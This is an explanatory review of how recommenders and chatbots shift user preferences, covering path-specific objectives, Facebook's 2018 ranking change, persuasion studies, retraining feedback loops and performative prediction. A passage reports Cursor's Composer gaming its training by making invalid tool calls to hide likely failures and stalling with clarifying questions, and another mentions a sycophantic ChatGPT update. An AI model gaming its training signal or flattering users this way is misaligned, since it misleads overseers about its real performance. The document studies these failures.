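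Suppose 60% of readers who see a football story join a football forum, while 40% of readers who don't see it join. Joining makes people interested in football, and nobody else is interested. A month later, a reader clicks on a ticket offer only if they are a forum member and interested in football.

The path-specific score for showing the story is the share of readers who would be members if they saw it and interested if they didn't, which means the readers who would join either way. If the story attracts another 20% of readers without putting off any of the 40% who would have joined anyway, the score is 40%. If it puts off all of that 40% and attracts the other 60%, the score is zero. A randomized trial couldn't tell these cases apart, because in both of them 60% of readers join if they see the story and 40% join if they don't.

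An analyst could assume that the story never puts anyone off, which would give 40%. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that such effects generally cannot be determined without stronger assumptions about how the data arise. Determining simpler path-specific effects commonly requires an assumption called cross-world independence, about how a person's response under one action relates to their state under another. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic.

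Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, but reply that effects over a single time step are an exception and that designers can calculate the score in a simulation, where they can make the necessary assumptions. They add that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the held preferences don't depend on the action. Such an estimate may still favor the wrong articles. A company that used a learned user simulator would also be relying on the simulator's assumptions about who would have joined the forum anyway. The company's logs can't test those assumptions, so a policy could exploit errors in them without the company noticing.

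### Objectives that leave something out

A missing influence channel is more serious when people care about what it affects. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that score only some of the attributes people value. An objective that covers readers' interests but omits their friendships would be incomplete in this sense, although the paper's analysis includes neither a learned model of people nor a preference-shift penalty.

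Suppose a site's owner values clicks and readers' trust equally, and the site starts with no clicks and a trust level of 10. Trust can be at most 10 − clicks²/4, so each additional click lowers that limit by more than the last. The policy maximizes clicks alone.

| Clicks | Trust | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | −15 | −5 |
| 20 | −90 | −70 |

The policy helps at first, so a short trial would make it look good. The theorem gives conditions under which the later loss is unlimited. Total value and the use of limited resources must both change continuously and rise with every attribute. For any level of value, the possible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.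 Under these conditions, optimizing any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it scores, but omits at least one, eventually brings total value below any given level.

Both of the last two conditions matter in the example. If trust could not fall below 6, the policy would stop at 4 clicks, with a total no worse than at the start. If each click lowered trust by only half a unit, the total would keep rising however low trust fell.

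Scoring more attributes doesn't help if one that can fall far enough is still missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried scoring every possible pair, and each choice eventually left people worse off than at the start. The theorem describes what happens in the limit of optimization, so it doesn't show how soon a real feed would do harm, or whether the feed has enough power over people to reach that limit.

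Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies. The first is to have the system keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but designers would have to prevent it from affecting many things, some of them unknown. A path-specific objective doesn't keep these attributes constant, because it holds preferences constant only in the calculation, not in the world. The second remedy is to keep revising the objective, which in the example would mean stopping at 2 clicks. For this to work, the system must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or hinder the revisions.

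### Publishers and parties on Facebook

In 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the new formula gave more weight to the probability that a post would produce an interaction, such as a like or a comment. So the ranking relied on predicted behavior, and none of the reports mentions a penalty on preference change.

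Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the company's point system. It gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, before adjusting for how the people were connected. Before that adjustment, four significant comments in an argument were worth 120 points, more than 100 likes.

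Publishers and political parties adapted to the change. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had raised the share of their posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions.

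These are the participants' own accounts, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest because its traffic had fallen. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. The documents don't show how much the angrier posts changed readers' beliefs. But they are fairly strong evidence that publishers adapt to a ranking formula, because several publishers said they had changed their behavior in response to it.

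A diagram with arrows only from the feed to its readers would omit this route, in which the ranking changes what publishers write and their posts then change readers. The route would also affect the baseline, because a random feed in 2019 would have drawn on posts written to succeed under the 2018 formula. A company that used that feed as its default would have treated any resulting anger as the natural course of people's preferences.

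Facebook's data scientists found that giving less weight to predicted sharing further down a chain of reshares reduced the spread of false content. The company made that change to its objective for civic and health posts in spring 2020, about two years after the overhaul. According to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if doing so would materially reduce interactions.

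### Covert and open persuasion

How much harm a missing arrow does depends on how strongly that channel affects people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared two channels in a field experiment with 3,160 people. They randomly gave participants one of three things:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
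- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because they assign people to open persuasion, while chatbots can't force users into such conversations.

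The result somewhat supports the idea that political beliefs are stable. If a chatbot trying to change people's views moved them by only a point, one with other aims would probably move them less. But the experiment covered a single policy, and the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. It doesn't show what a chatbot could achieve if RL let it search for the topics and users where it has the most effect.

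The gap between the two channels would matter to a company that penalizes its policy for predicted preference shifts. A model fitted only to covert persuasion would predict a shift of about 1 point from arguing with users. If it made the same prediction for open debates, a policy that drew users into them could move opinion by 21 points but be penalized for only about 1.

The effects of open persuasion can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system moved people by 12.9 points immediately, but by 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. A penalty based on the immediate change would therefore mostly count influence that doesn't last.

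## Recommenders and chatbots retrained on behavior they have shaped

A model of how people respond goes out of date, so a company has to refit it periodically. Most of the new data comes from people the current policy has already influenced, so errors in one model can pass into the next. Researchers have studied this loop in simulated recommenders and in chatbots. Their studies don't include a preference-shift penalty, but such a penalty would depend on the same kind of data.

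### What the logs leave out

Suppose a model wrongly predicts that readers will ignore opera reviews. The feed stops showing them, so the logs contain no clicks on them, and the next model is trained without data that would correct the prediction. The opposite error is easier to correct. If the model overrates football, the feed shows more football, readers ignore it, and the new data lower the estimate.

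Retraining therefore tends to correct errors that the policy exploits, but only if the logs record the quantity that the model got wrong. In the earlier example of three feeds, the model underestimated how much feed C would shift users' preferences. Deploying feed C would add many of its sessions to the logs, but those sessions record clicks, and the model had already predicted feed C's engagement correctly, so the error could persist however much new data was collected.

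Clicks also depend on what the feed showed. Suppose a reader likes football and opera equally and clicks on half the articles about each. A feed that shows 90 football articles and 10 opera articles gets 45 clicks on football and 5 on opera. A model that counts clicks without adjusting for how many articles on each topic were shown will estimate that the reader prefers football nine to one. If the next feed shows only the apparent favorite, the new logs will contain no clicks on opera.

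Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders retrained on behavior they had shaped. They call the problem algorithmic confounding, because users' clicks mix their own preferences with the influence of earlier recommendations. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. Users knew about 98% of an item's value to them in advance, and each picked one item per round. A user would choose the tenth item on the list over the first only if it was worth at least about 6.3 times as much to them.

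The study compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true preferences. The four ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends had chosen, or by patterns in everyone's past choices (a method called matrix factorization). Chaney and colleagues ran two training schedules, with ten random seeds each:

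- **Trained once.** Users saw only new items in random order for 50 rounds. The recommender then learned from their choices and ran for another 50 rounds without retraining.
- **Retrained every round.** The random period lasted ten rounds, and the recommender then retrained on all past choices in each of the next 90.

(The paper also gives a figure of 1,000 rounds, which doesn't fit either schedule.)

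Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behavior became by pairing each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. They compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

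When the recommenders were trained only once, users' behavior became slightly more similar than the ideal, then returned to the ideal level. With retraining, every recommender except the random one made users' behavior more similar than the ideal, and this excess grew with each cycle, with no matching gain in value to users. The users who lost the most value were generally those whose behavior had become most like their neighbors'.

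The recommender trained once learned from 50 rounds of nearly random exposure, while the repeatedly retrained one started with only ten, so some of the difference between them could come from poorer initial data. The simulation also assumes that a second similar item is worth as much to a user as the first. Chaney and colleagues expect the harm would look larger if users valued variety.

The users' true preferences never changed in this simulation, but a preference-dynamics model that treated their choices as a direct record of what they wanted would still infer that their tastes were converging. A penalty based on that model could lower a policy's score for shifts that never happened. If the company estimated its baseline from the same logs, the convergence could instead be counted as natural. Carroll and colleagues' penalized recommender avoids the simplest form of this mistake because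 its model accounts for which items were on offer, but it relies on the assumed choice rule being right.

An accuracy test on held-out logs may not reveal the problem. Chaney and colleagues point out that such a test favors recommenders that resemble the one that produced the logs.

### A baseline that follows the users

Once the policy had influenced most users, even a perfect record of preferences would be a poor guide to how preferences develop without it, because few uninfluenced people would be left. A baseline estimated from current users would then shift along with their preferences.

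Suppose a company measures readers' interest in political scandal and sets the original level to 0. Its policy keeps steered readers 1 unit above whatever the current baseline is, because the penalty makes any larger shift unprofitable. After each round, the company re-estimates the baseline. Half the data comes from steered readers, and the other half matches the current baseline:

next baseline = ½ × baseline + ½ × (baseline + 1) = baseline + ½

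| Round | Baseline | Steered readers | Reported shift | Shift from original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

After ten re-estimates the baseline has moved 5 units, but the company has measured a shift of 1 unit each time. A heavier penalty would slow the drift without stopping it. For example, a penalty that cut the permitted shift to half a unit would still let the baseline rise by a quarter of a unit per round.

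The drift depends on what is assumed about the other half of the data. Those readers might match the current baseline because they pick up interests from everyone else, or because the company fills half of its training set with the old model's predictions. If they stayed at 0 instead, the baseline would settle at 1 and the steered readers at 2. More generally, if a share p of the data comes from steered readers and the rest stay at 0, the baseline settles at p/(1 − p), which is 9 units at 90% and 99 units at 99%. Pooling data from a small unaffected minority with everyone else's therefore limits the drift, but only at a high level.

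Tomašev and colleagues, whose simulated assistants pull users toward a lagging estimate of their values, derive a related result for a user who tries to keep up with steadily drifting social norms. Stronger influence from the assistant leaves the user further behind society but doesn't change the gap between the user and the estimate. At the paper's default settings, the user ends up 20 steps of drift behind society with no influence from the assistant, 40 steps behind with the default influence, and 100 steps behind with four times that influence. A company that monitored only the gap between its users and its estimates would see no difference between these cases. Tomašev and colleagues derive this result from equations, which they don't fit to real people.

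### Drift and the incentive to cause it

In the scandal example, the policy benefits from the rising baseline, but nothing in its training rewards it for raising the baseline. The loop is passive because training optimizes the policy only against the current model, and the drift is a by-product. An incentive to shape the data arises only if something selects policies for their results across several rounds of retraining.

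To see the difference, suppose each unit of interest above the original level adds 1 point of engagement, and the penalty is half the square of the measured shift. As before, the baseline rises by half the shift after each round.

| Policy | Shift in round 1 | Score in round 1 | Baseline in round 2 | Score in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each round separately | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
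| Best for both rounds together | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.625 |

Both policies use a shift of 1 in the second round. The second policy gives up an eighth of a point at the start to make the next model more lenient, and gains a quarter of a point later. Over ten rounds, the best opening shift would be 5.5. A company could create this incentive by accident, for example by trying several training set-ups and keeping the one with the best results over three months in which the model was refitted many times.

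Krueger and colleagues showed in simulations that population-based training, a form of selection across training rounds, can reveal this kind of incentive. The evidence for the passive loop also comes mostly from simulations, such as those by Chaney and colleagues. Deployed assistants provide some evidence that policies affect their own training data, but not that they do so to influence a later model.

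Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on real users' responses as often as every five hours. Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

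Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but the team noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both behaviors paid off within a single round, so ordinary RL is enough to explain them. As far as the account shows, they also changed only the records and not the users. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who complain when an assistant fails them. Such complaints are a good defense against broken tool calls, but they would be a weaker one against influence that left users content with worse work. In an A/B test, two of the measures Cursor reports improved, with users keeping 2.28% more edits and sending dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Both measures would also improve if an assistant talked people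 into accepting its code, although nothing suggests that Composer did so.

Companies have good reasons to train on such responses. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user feedback as a cheap, large-scale supplement to limited internal testing. But approval can be a misleading signal even in a single round of training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more likely to flatter users and agree with them. Results from a small A/B test had looked good, but the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. A feedback loop would also require ChatGPT to have changed what its users approved of, and the episode doesn't show that.

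### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a loop already connects language models with their users. Models learn beliefs from human data and repeat them to people. This reinforces people's beliefs, which then enter the data for the next model. The hypothesis predicts a loss of diversity and, eventually, entire populations stuck with false beliefs.

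Their mathematical model has one AI system and many users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user makes a noisy measurement in every round and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines the estimates of all the users. The users treat it as independent evidence although it already contains their own views, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The population locks in to a false value if

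number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 1. Above that threshold, confidence grows with every pass through the loop, and chance errors in early measurements soon outweigh anything learned later. In simulations with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value, while runs with a product of 0.9 approached the truth.

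Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so having millions of users may not make the threshold easy to cross. If the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among its users, the product equals the users' trust in the AI, and lock-in requires them to consider its stated confidence more reliable than their own.

The researchers also ran a simulation in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that summarized their views and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

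An authority that faithfully averaged opinions would have kept the group near 0.5, so the language model's own bias may have caused much of the shift to that end point. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated people also received no new evidence from the world, and they want future simulations to include it.

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT models through a free website. It covers 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to extract concepts from the rest, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree, and their main measure is how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

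On this measure, the diversity of users' messages fell over the year for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. The trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, though the result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was ambiguous on other measures of diversity.

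A further test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for identity, date, language and other factors. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six combinations of measure and data, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07, based on 181 users.

Besides having learned from different human data, a new version may be better at some tasks or refuse different requests, either of which could change what people ask about. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that people settled into habits of phrasing within a few sessions, but began exploring again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study concerns wording, not beliefs, and moving to a different model is a larger change than a version update. It still shows that changing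 models can alter what people write without any feedback loop through training data.

A change in who uses the service could also look like a change in what people think. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months of 2024. Simple factual queries fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all tasks because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones, while individuals' habits barely changed. They also found that the WildChat dataset overrepresents highly active users and identifies people by IP address, which can count one person as several or several people as one.

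These findings cast more doubt on the population trends in WildChat than on the test that controls for identity, though that test depends on the same addresses. They don't refute the hypothesis, because Hicke and Tomlinson measured features such as tasks and message complexity, which could stay the same while people's beliefs change. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments, or that outside researchers build a browser extension that randomly alters chatbots' replies.

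### Randomized exposure and its limits

If a company records what it showed and how likely it was to show it, it can correct some of the confounding by weighting the clicks. In the example of football and opera, it divides the clicks on each topic by the probability that the feed would show that topic. The 45 clicks on football become 45/0.9 = 50, and the 5 on opera become 5/0.1 = 50, which recovers the reader's equal liking for both. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make retrained recommenders more useful and their users' behavior less uniform.

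Weighting becomes unreliable when the feed rarely shows something. If it showed opera once in a thousand articles, a single click would count as a thousand, and if it never showed opera, there would be no clicks to weight. Preference change makes this worse because it depends on whole sequences of articles. Suppose a feed picks one of ten topics at random at each step. Any given ten-step sequence will appear on average only once in ten billion sessions, so a company must still rely on a model to predict the effects of most sequences.

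Random recommendations supply the missing data directly, but they have drawbacks for users and the company. In their work on YouTube Music, Hsu and colleagues note that poor versions tested in live experiments can drive people away, that reliable results take time, and that a new user who has a bad first experience can't have another first experience. Their user simulator reduces the need for such experiments, but it estimated people's "true" tastes from what they played in the weeks after signing up, which the service's recommendations had already influenced. They argue that this influence fades over a longer period because people also search for music themselves. But a longer period also gives the recommender more time to change people's tastes.

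To protect a baseline from the drift described earlier, a company could keep a random group of readers on a feed that doesn't try to steer them, and estimate the baseline from that group alone. About 9,600 readers would be enough to measure a proportion near 50% to within one percentage point. The company would need a similar number in every subgroup that required its own baseline, and would have to keep them all on a less engaging feed for as long as preferences take to change. It would also have to keep measuring readers who left the service.

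Such a group must start before the influence does. If someone switches to a random feed after a year with a steering one, researchers can observe only how that person's preferences develop after steering. Those preferences might have developed differently without steering, and no later experiment can show how they would have changed during that year.

New users don't fully solve the problem, because the service can still influence them through friends who use it and publishers who write for its ranking formula. If the protected readers pick up half of the steered readers' total shift this way, the baseline in the scandal example still settles 1 unit too high, even though the company estimates it only from people it never steered.

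## Loan applicants and music listeners who respond to the deployed model

A model can fit its data well and still be wrong once a company uses it, because people respond to what the company does with the predictions. Suppose a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that change their own target. Retraining helps in some cases, but each new model changes people again. The work in this section concerns models of outcomes and behavior, and policies trained on them, that become outdated because a company deploys them. None of it uses a preference-shift penalty.

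### Stable and optimal predictions

Most machine-learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues instead treat the population as a function of the deployed model. Each model is judged by its average error on the population that it produces, which they call its *performative risk*. They define two goals:

- A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the population that this model produces. Retraining on that population returns the same model.
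- A model is *optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest of any model's.

Suppose a music service predicts that each listener will play t hours of jazz a week, and recommends more jazz when t is higher. The recommendations make people listen more and make their listening hours more similar. Average listening is 1 + 0.5t hours, and the variance is 1 − 0.2t. The prediction's average squared error is the variance plus the square of the difference between average listening and t.

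| Prediction t | Average hours | Variance | Error once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

If the service starts at t = 0, its listeners average 1 hour, so the best fit to the data is t = 1. Once the service deploys that prediction, the average rises to 1.5 hours. Repeated retraining gives t = 1.5, then t = 1.75, and settles at the stable point, t = 2, where the prediction matches the average.

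The error is lowest at t = 2.4. This prediction is 0.2 hours too high, which adds 0.04 to the error, but the extra jazz reduces the variance by 0.08. The service has improved its accuracy by making people more predictable. Retraining would undo this. On the data that t = 2.4 produces, a prediction of 2.2 appears to cut the error from 0.56 to 0.52, but its error once deployed is 0.57. Further retraining brings the prediction back to 2.

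The same thing happens in an example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which the chance of an event depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 75%, and the event then happens 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower expected loss because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

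Retraining fits each new model to the current population, so it never favors a model for how it would change people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops algorithms that directly minimize performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the population that results from deploying it. These algorithms can therefore favor a model because it changes people in ways that reduce its loss. The company benefits from the lower risk, but the people it makes predictions about may prefer the stable model.

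A stable model can still have a large influence. For example, listeners play twice as much jazz at t = 2 as at t = 0. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if no one can use the data it induces to show that it is suboptimal. Even excellent accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the outcome the model caused.

Optimizing over people's response also exposes a company to errors in its model of that response. Suppose the music service thinks each unit of t reduces the variance by 0.3, when the true figure is 0.2. It will choose t = 2.6 and expect an error of 0.31. The actual error will be 0.57, only slightly lower than at the stable point.

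### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the population's sensitivity, the most the population can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least average distance the data points must move to turn one population into the other. The error function must curve upward by at least γ, and its slope can change by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.

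For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the population must move by less than one unit for each unit of change in the prediction. In the jazz example, the average moves by half a unit, and each retraining halves the remaining distance to 2. If the average were 1 + 1.5t, retraining from a prediction of zero would give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger predictions.

Retraining can also fail when people's response to a prediction jumps. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable prediction exists. Such jumps are common because institutions often act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. They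 cite data from Wisconsin public schools in which the graduation rate jumps at the threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, 45% of them from people who had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It predicted default from ten features. Simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. After each retraining, every applicant changed these features to look safer:

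new feature = original feature − ε × the model's weight on it

ε is higher when applicants can change their features more easily. If the model gives open credit lines a weight of 0.5 and ε is 2, every applicant lowers that feature by one standard deviation, but their real chance of default stays the same.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. The simulation met the theorem's condition only at ε = 0.01. A slower method, which adjusts the model by one small step per round, also settled for small values of ε, although none of them met its stricter condition. Retraining can therefore work even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Only the starting records were real. The researchers chose the formula for how applicants respond, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react to a lender's model.

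Farina and Perdomo prove that a company can reach a form of stability by choosing at random among several models. Their proof uses *no-regret* learning methods, whose average error approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, has this property when the error function is convex. If the company keeps every model such a method produces and picks one at random each time, the mixture is approximately stable. This holds however people respond, even if they react to the whole history of deployed models.

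In the example with the jump, an even mixture of 0.5 and a slightly higher prediction is nearly stable. Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so no single prediction does better than 0.5. But the company is now in effect deciding people's outcomes by coin toss. The theorem limits how much the company could gain by switching to another model, but not how much it influences people.

### Policies that change their environment

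*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended these ideas from predictions to policies. In this framework, a deployed policy can change both the reward for each action and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A recommender, for example, can change who uses it and how they respond. A stable policy earns the most reward of any policy in the environment that it produces. An optimal policy earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy would produce.

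In their example with two actions, if a policy picks action A with probability p, then A yields 0.5 − εp and B yields 0.5 + εp. With ε = 0.2, a policy that always picks B yields 0.5 and is stable. A policy that picks A a quarter of the time gets 0.45 from A and 0.55 from B, for an average of 0.525, which is the highest possible. Retraining would replace this policy, because B yields more than A in the environment the policy produces. The optimal policy resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, which showed people unpopular articles because doing so made other articles more popular.

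Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if a small change in the policy causes only a limited change in the environment and the training objective includes a large enough regularization term, which favors policies that spread their actions over many situations. With ten states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes each reward count 10% less than one a step earlier, the required weight on that term is about 2 million. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total reward is at most 10, so reward would have almost no effect on a policy trained with that weight. This is a worst-case bound, and retraining may well converge with a much smaller weight.

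*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first algorithm proved to reach an approximately optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. The algorithm deploys pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions, and compares the rewards they earn once the environment has responded. It uses many such comparisons to determine which way to change the policy.

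The proof assumes that people's response changes smoothly with the policy, that every state occurs reasonably often under any policy, and that the regularization is again strong compared with the response. The number of policies to evaluate grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the permitted error requires evaluating at least 16 times as many.

In a simulation, Chen and Huang's method earned a higher reward than retraining. Each evaluation on real people would require deploying a policy and waiting for them to change. The method measures how changes in people affect the reward, so if manipulating people raises the reward, its measurements would tend to show that.

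In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether random mixtures of policies can remove the need for assumptions, as they do for predictions. They can for *local* stability, but not always for *global* stability. Both compare the mixture with alternative policies, but local stability weights each situation by how often it arises under the deployed policies, while global stability weights it by how often it would arise under the alternative. A learning algorithm can always reach local stability. In one of Mandal's examples, every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

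The difference between local and global stability matters when an alternative policy would lead people into situations that the deployed policies rarely produce. A locally stable mixture of policies may look unbeatable because the comparison gives those situations little weight. Mandal shows that an algorithm can get close to global stability if the transition probabilities vary only within a limited range across policies. Even then, a gap can remain however much the algorithm learns from the observed sessions.

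### How often to retrain

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same population, whatever the company deployed before. But people may take weeks or months to adjust. Suppose a prediction of 1 would eventually raise jazz listeners' average listening from 1 hour to 1.5, but they move only a tenth of the remaining distance each week. After one week, the average would be only 1.05 hours. A preference-dynamics model fitted to one-week trials could therefore underestimate the eventual shift by a factor of ten.

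Retraining more often gets this population to the stable point sooner but requires training many more models. If the service retrains every week, average listening comes within 0.1 hours of the stable level after 45 weeks and 45 models. If it retrains every ten weeks, reaching that level takes 58 weeks but only six models.

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, study this tradeoff for policies. In their framework, the environment in each round depends on the deployed policy and on the previous environment. They compare three schedules:

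- retraining after every round
- keeping each policy for several rounds before retraining
- keeping each policy for several rounds, then retraining on data from all of them

The guarantees hold only if the effect of past environments fades. In simulations, the schedule that combined data from several rounds converged significantly faster than the other two and found better policies. The theory suggests that it also needs less data per round when the environment depends strongly on its past. But the best interval depends on how fast people adjust, and a company would have to learn that from the same records.

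All three schedules aim for a stable policy, so they don't limit how far people's preferences move before the policy stabilizes. Outside events can also make a model outdated, and a company that waits for people to finish responding may miss them. At Taobao, a policy's simulated advantage shrank within a month, though that test didn't show why.

### Listeners who choose what the recommender learns

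People can respond to a model without changing their tastes. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether music listeners change their behavior based on what they think a recommender learns from. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results.

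Participants used a music player that the researchers had built, with buttons to like, dislike, skip or restart a song. Each person had two five-minute sessions. The software chose songs at random from a bank of 196 and ignored what the listener did, so differences between the groups came from what the researchers had told them.

At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, each participant also received one of three instructions at random:

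- the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes
- the algorithm would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song
- they should behave as they would on a service such as Spotify

People who were told about likes and dislikes rated 2.9 more songs than the third group, while those told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer. The first of these groups rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by the second. The instructions had no significant effect on average listening time. They may have affected how much listening time varied from song to song, but those effects were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

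The promise of recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and make 6.9 more clicks on the other controls. They listened to each song for roughly a fifth less time. The number of songs rated rose by 4.7 among people who often used music services and by 1.5 among the rest, presumably because frequent users had more to gain from good recommendations.

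Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instruction about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them, and that people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls nobody had mentioned. Trying to please the researchers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain some of the extra likes. The sessions were also short, and real services rarely explain what their algorithms learn from.

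In a survey afterward, many participants described similar habits outside the study. One had liked a song they hated in the experiment, hoping to hear more punk. Others ignored things they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't show them too many. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers and put the share who clearly described such behavior at 47%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 19 percentage points.

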